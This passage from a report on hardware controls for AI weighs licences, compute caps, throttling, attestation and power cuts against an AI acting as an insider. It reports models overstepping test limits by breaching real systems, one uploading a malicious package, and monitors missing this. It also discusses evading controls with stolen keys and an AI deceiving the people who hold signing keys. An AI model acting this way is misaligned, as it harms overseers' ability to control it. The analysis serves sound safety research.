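On-chip enforcement is the only approach in the table that could stop a forbidden run automatically; the others depend on governments to respond in time. However, a cheating owner would have to alter the training computation to evade several of the others, which can make training much slower, whereas an owner who evades on-chip enforcement with a stolen attestation key can train at full speed.

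Sensors could expose secrets about the models they monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. A slower sensor would probably leak less, and their classifier worked nearly as well when they kept only one reading in 256.

### The trust that remains

Even when the two sides don't need a processor they both trust, the verifier still has to trust its own hashing device. That device sits in a building the owner controls, so it needs a tamper-evident case and regular inspection. The owner has to be sure that the verifier's sensors contain no hidden transmitter. Both problems are easier than securing a GPU, because the devices can be simple and each side can choose its own supplier for the parts it relies on.

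The recomputation site is harder to arrange because it handles the owner's models and customer data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes rerunning selected parts of fine-tuning or ordinary use inside a TEE, but the verifier would then depend on a chip vendor again. Baker and colleagues would divide control of the site. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the owner would control the room, block radio signals and search people as they left.

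Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya's CPU program could make it easier to achieve, because the site might need only a few dozen ordinary servers chosen by the verifier. The verifier needs only a pass or fail for each sample, so the results of 3,200 checks would fit in 400 bytes. The owner could refuse to let anything else leave the room.

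## Would a hardware layer restrain the AI system itself?

The designers of taps, sensors and licences mostly planned for a dishonest owner, but an honest owner's AI system might still act against the owner's wishes. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, point out that ordinary access control assumes an accountable person started every program, so approving the person amounts to approving the program. An AI agent breaks that assumption because it can use the permissions its user gave it to do things the user never wanted, so Ma and Forzani treat the AI as an insider.

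### An insider without hands

An AI system can't open a server or fit an interposer, so without a human accomplice it couldn't carry out TEE.fail or break into a sealed enclosure. But several other attacks on secure hardware require no physical access. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors using only software, and Google's researchers needed only administrator access to load their own microcode. An AI that controlled the software on many servers could try a software attack on all of them at once.

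Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to block non-invasive attacks because those attacks scale. If the opponent is an AI, flaws in the firmware matter more, and the enclosure, one of the hardest parts to build, matters less.

### Which controls would still work

A control is most useful here if it needs neither the AI's cooperation nor software that the AI could alter.

| Control | What it could still do | How it could fail |
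|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Stop the chips when people decline to renew it | The AI deceives the signers, or moves to unlicensed chips |
| Compute cap | Keep the AI from training a large successor on those chips | The AI does harm within the cap |
| Limit on outgoing data | Slow or prevent copying of the model's weights | The AI sends something small but harmful |
| Physical power cut | Stop everything in the building | Nobody acts in time |
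| Remote attestation | Show which model and software a machine loaded | The approved model is itself the problem, or takes over the software after launch |

Chips stop by default when their licence expires, so nobody has to detect misbehaviour by the AI first. But the example licence in Petrie's firmware scheme lasts about six and a half days, so people who lost trust in a model on the first day would have to wait most of a week for the chips to stop. Shorter licences would reduce that wait.

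A compute cap designed for training barely restrains a finished model. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a cap of 10^25 operations would let it process

10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^13

or 50 trillion tokens. A budget meant to restrain a working agent would have to be far smaller.

Limits on outgoing data protect the weights well. At the one megabyte per second that inspectors might allow a group of chips, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days. Petrie and colleagues suggest also encrypting the weights before they leave a flexHEG device, which could make a stolen copy useless elsewhere. But attack code or a message to an accomplice might be only a few kilobytes and take a fraction of a second to send. Only complete disconnection would keep the AI from acting on outside systems, and it would also make the AI much less useful.

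Cutting the power is the simplest control and doesn't depend on cryptography or the chip's maker. Software can't reach a breaker that works only by hand, but it might reach one connected to the building's network. A power cut also stops every other job in the building, so operators would hesitate to use it on suspicion alone.

Ma and Forzani instead propose circuits that would slow a GPU down by restricting the fast memory that supplies data to its processing units. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, delaying replies from the chip's shared cache cut the speed of generating text by 80%, and shrinking the cache cut the speed of reading prompts by the same amount. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than 60 microseconds at a typical A100 clock speed. Most of the graphics and scientific programs they tried slowed down far less.

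An 80% cut makes a job take five times as long, which would give people time to investigate. But nobody has built the circuits into a chip, and Ma and Forzani leave the problem of detecting a misbehaving AI to others. They also assume that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the circuits, and that no software can reach them.

### Counting operations is not judging them

None of these controls can distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. Hardware can count operations and identify a program by its hash, but the same model can use the same number of operations to repair a bank's software or to break into it.

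*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a scheme for governing AI agents that is designed around this gap. In each period, people affected by an agent pledge a special currency for or against letting it run. If support exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent gets a signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date, which the chip enforces.

Hardware attests to facts about what the agent did, such as which model ran, how much computation it used, and whether it stayed inside its sandbox (a restricted software environment). Deciding whether the agent caused harm requires an audit or something like a court, with a right of appeal. If the finding of harm stands, the company running the agent loses a deposit, which goes to the people harmed.

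This works best when the outcome is easy to establish, such as whether an electricity grid stayed up. Chandra and colleagues consider it unsuitable where harm is diffuse, delayed or disputed. They also exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, where they rely instead on a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise. People outside the scheme have to make the hardest judgement, which is where to set that ceiling.

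The agent may also influence the people who vote on it, which Chandra and colleagues call the central open problem. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the pledges on one side, that side's weight is

*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

Five supporters who pledge 4 each have a combined weight of (5 × 2)² = 100, which outweighs a single objector who pledges 36 and has a weight of 36. The formula limits the power of a rich minority, but it also rewards an agent that is good at persuading people. If the agent persuades five more people to pledge 4 each, the number of supporters doubles and their weight quadruples to (10 × 2)² = 400.

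Hardware can more easily recognize a harmful command when the harm depends on something measurable. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a separate computer between an AI and the machine it controls to check every command against signed rules. In a self-driving car, for example, a rule could limit the steering angle according to the car's speed. The paper tests the idea on a small language model that had to find routes across grid maps. On 7 × 7 maps, the model's success rate was 10% on its own and 100% when the checker rejected illegal moves and made it try again.

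A grid map is a very easy case because its rules are complete and exact. Wang and colleagues also offer a formal proof that the AI's commands will be acceptable, but the proof assumes that people have written adequate rules. It supports only the narrower claim that the AI can't tamper with those rules.

Rules can miss harm that depends on context. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions using a trusted execution environment (TEE), gives the example of a drug dose within the permitted range that is dangerous in combination with another drug. Checking only that the output has a permitted form would not catch this danger.

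Asking the AI to check its own understanding of the rules may not solve this either. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports ongoing work showing that even simplified versions of this task are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Many ordinary cases could still be easy. Young sees hardware limits as a backstop for situations the rules don't cover.

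### How good is AI at finding flaws?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about 15 benchmarks, most of which measured the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

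Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding new flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded serious flaws at 262% above their 2025 level, but companies were also spending much more to find them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of its own model. The researchers gave Mythos Preview flaws that an earlier model had found in the Firefox browser, and it turned them into working attacks 181 times. The earlier model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a hypervisor but couldn't turn it into a working attack.

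In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

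Nearly all of this evidence concerns software. The evidence on firmware and hardware is thinner, and some of it comes from companies that sell chips or chip technology:

- Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity Must Prepare for AI Driven Hardware Exploitation* (2026) reported in May that researchers had used Mythos to find and exploit a kernel memory flaw on Apple's M5 chip. The kernel is software, so this is not clear evidence of a flaw in the silicon.
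- Intel's Mhassni (2026), in *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs*, described Mythos as able to find unknown flaws "across software and platform layers".
- The chip-technology company Arteris, in *AI-Accelerated Software Security Vulnerability Discovery*, lists smartphone firmware among the places where Mythos found flaws.

In *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, Arteris counts 566 recorded hardware flaws in 2025, up from 115 in 2020. Some of that growth may reflect more people looking for them. Arteris argues that a hardware flaw can't spread as widely as a bug in open-source software, which may end up in tens of thousands of products. That argument is less reassuring for AI chips, because a few designs account for most of the world's frontier computing power.

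None of these accounts describes a test of a licence check, an off-switch or a flexHEG. They are good reason to assume that AI could find flaws in complicated enforcement firmware. They are much weaker evidence that it could find flaws in a small circuit that only checks signatures, especially if the circuit's designers have proved it correct.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because developers can use the same models to find bugs before release. Finding bugs this way should also help with firmware and future chips, but it won't help much with flaws in silicon that data centres have already installed.

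### When models reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

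In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It had also looked for ways to pay for a phone number, which suggests an AI might try to buy help it couldn't provide itself.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to misread evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. The incidents therefore don't show how a model would behave if it were trying to defeat a hardware restriction.

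The four incidents also didn't test a hardware enforcement layer, but we can work out roughly what one would have done. Attestation would probably have passed, since the machines were running the intended models. A licence for the tests would have been valid. Each run involved one copy of a model working for 10 to 34 hours, which is far too little computation to reach a cap on frontier training. Disconnecting the machines would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic also believes.

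However, disconnection has to be more than a software setting, because a missing cable is much harder for a model to get past. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.

Slowing or stopping a chip in response to bad behaviour would have been less reliable, because it depends on a monitor to identify that behaviour correctly. When Anthropic later tested new monitors on the transcripts, those that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

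### Do physical limits hold against any intelligence?

Some researchers hope for guarantees that would hold no matter how capable AI becomes. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that no system, however intelligent, can "do what is provably impossible". They propose that AI systems supply proofs that their recommended actions are safe, so that simple, reliable hardware could check the proofs. The forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* puts the case for hardware more bluntly: "If you control AI hardware, you control AI."

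Tegmark and Omohundro are right about what is impossible, but their proof applies to a real device only if the device matches it. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the related objection that someone still has to show that the proof's model of the world is accurate enough. AMD's faulty signature check is an example of a sound theory implemented badly.

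Nobody has proved that today's signature schemes can't be broken by a method faster than trial and error, and a very intelligent AI might be good at finding one. Wang and colleagues say that even an infinitely intelligent AI would have no such method. They calculate that finding a 256-bit key by trial and error would take about 6 × 10^47 years if everyone on Earth contributed a 128-core processor. For well-studied schemes, an undiscovered shortcut is probably a smaller risk than a mistake in the chip.

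The forum post's slogan overstates what hardware control can do. Whoever controls the hardware can decide whether an AI runs, how fast it runs and what it connects to, but not what it does with the access people give it. That control covers only chips with the enforcement layer. According to the post, no flexHEG project was active at the time.

People may be the weakest part of the system. Wang and colleagues would keep signing keys in USB devices and use them only on offline terminals, which could stay switched off between signings. They would also allow rules that require several signatures. These precautions make it hard to steal the keys, but they don't stop an AI from persuading the people who hold them.

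In the earlier three-of-five example, a thief with a 10% chance of getting each key had only a 0.9% chance of getting enough of them. An AI with the same chance of deceiving each signer could tell all five the same convincing story, such as that firmware it helped write needs an urgent repair. The signers might then all believe it or all reject it, which could raise the AI's chance of success to nearly 10%. Signers could reduce this risk by having separate teams examine each update without the AI's help, but that would also delay genuine repairs.
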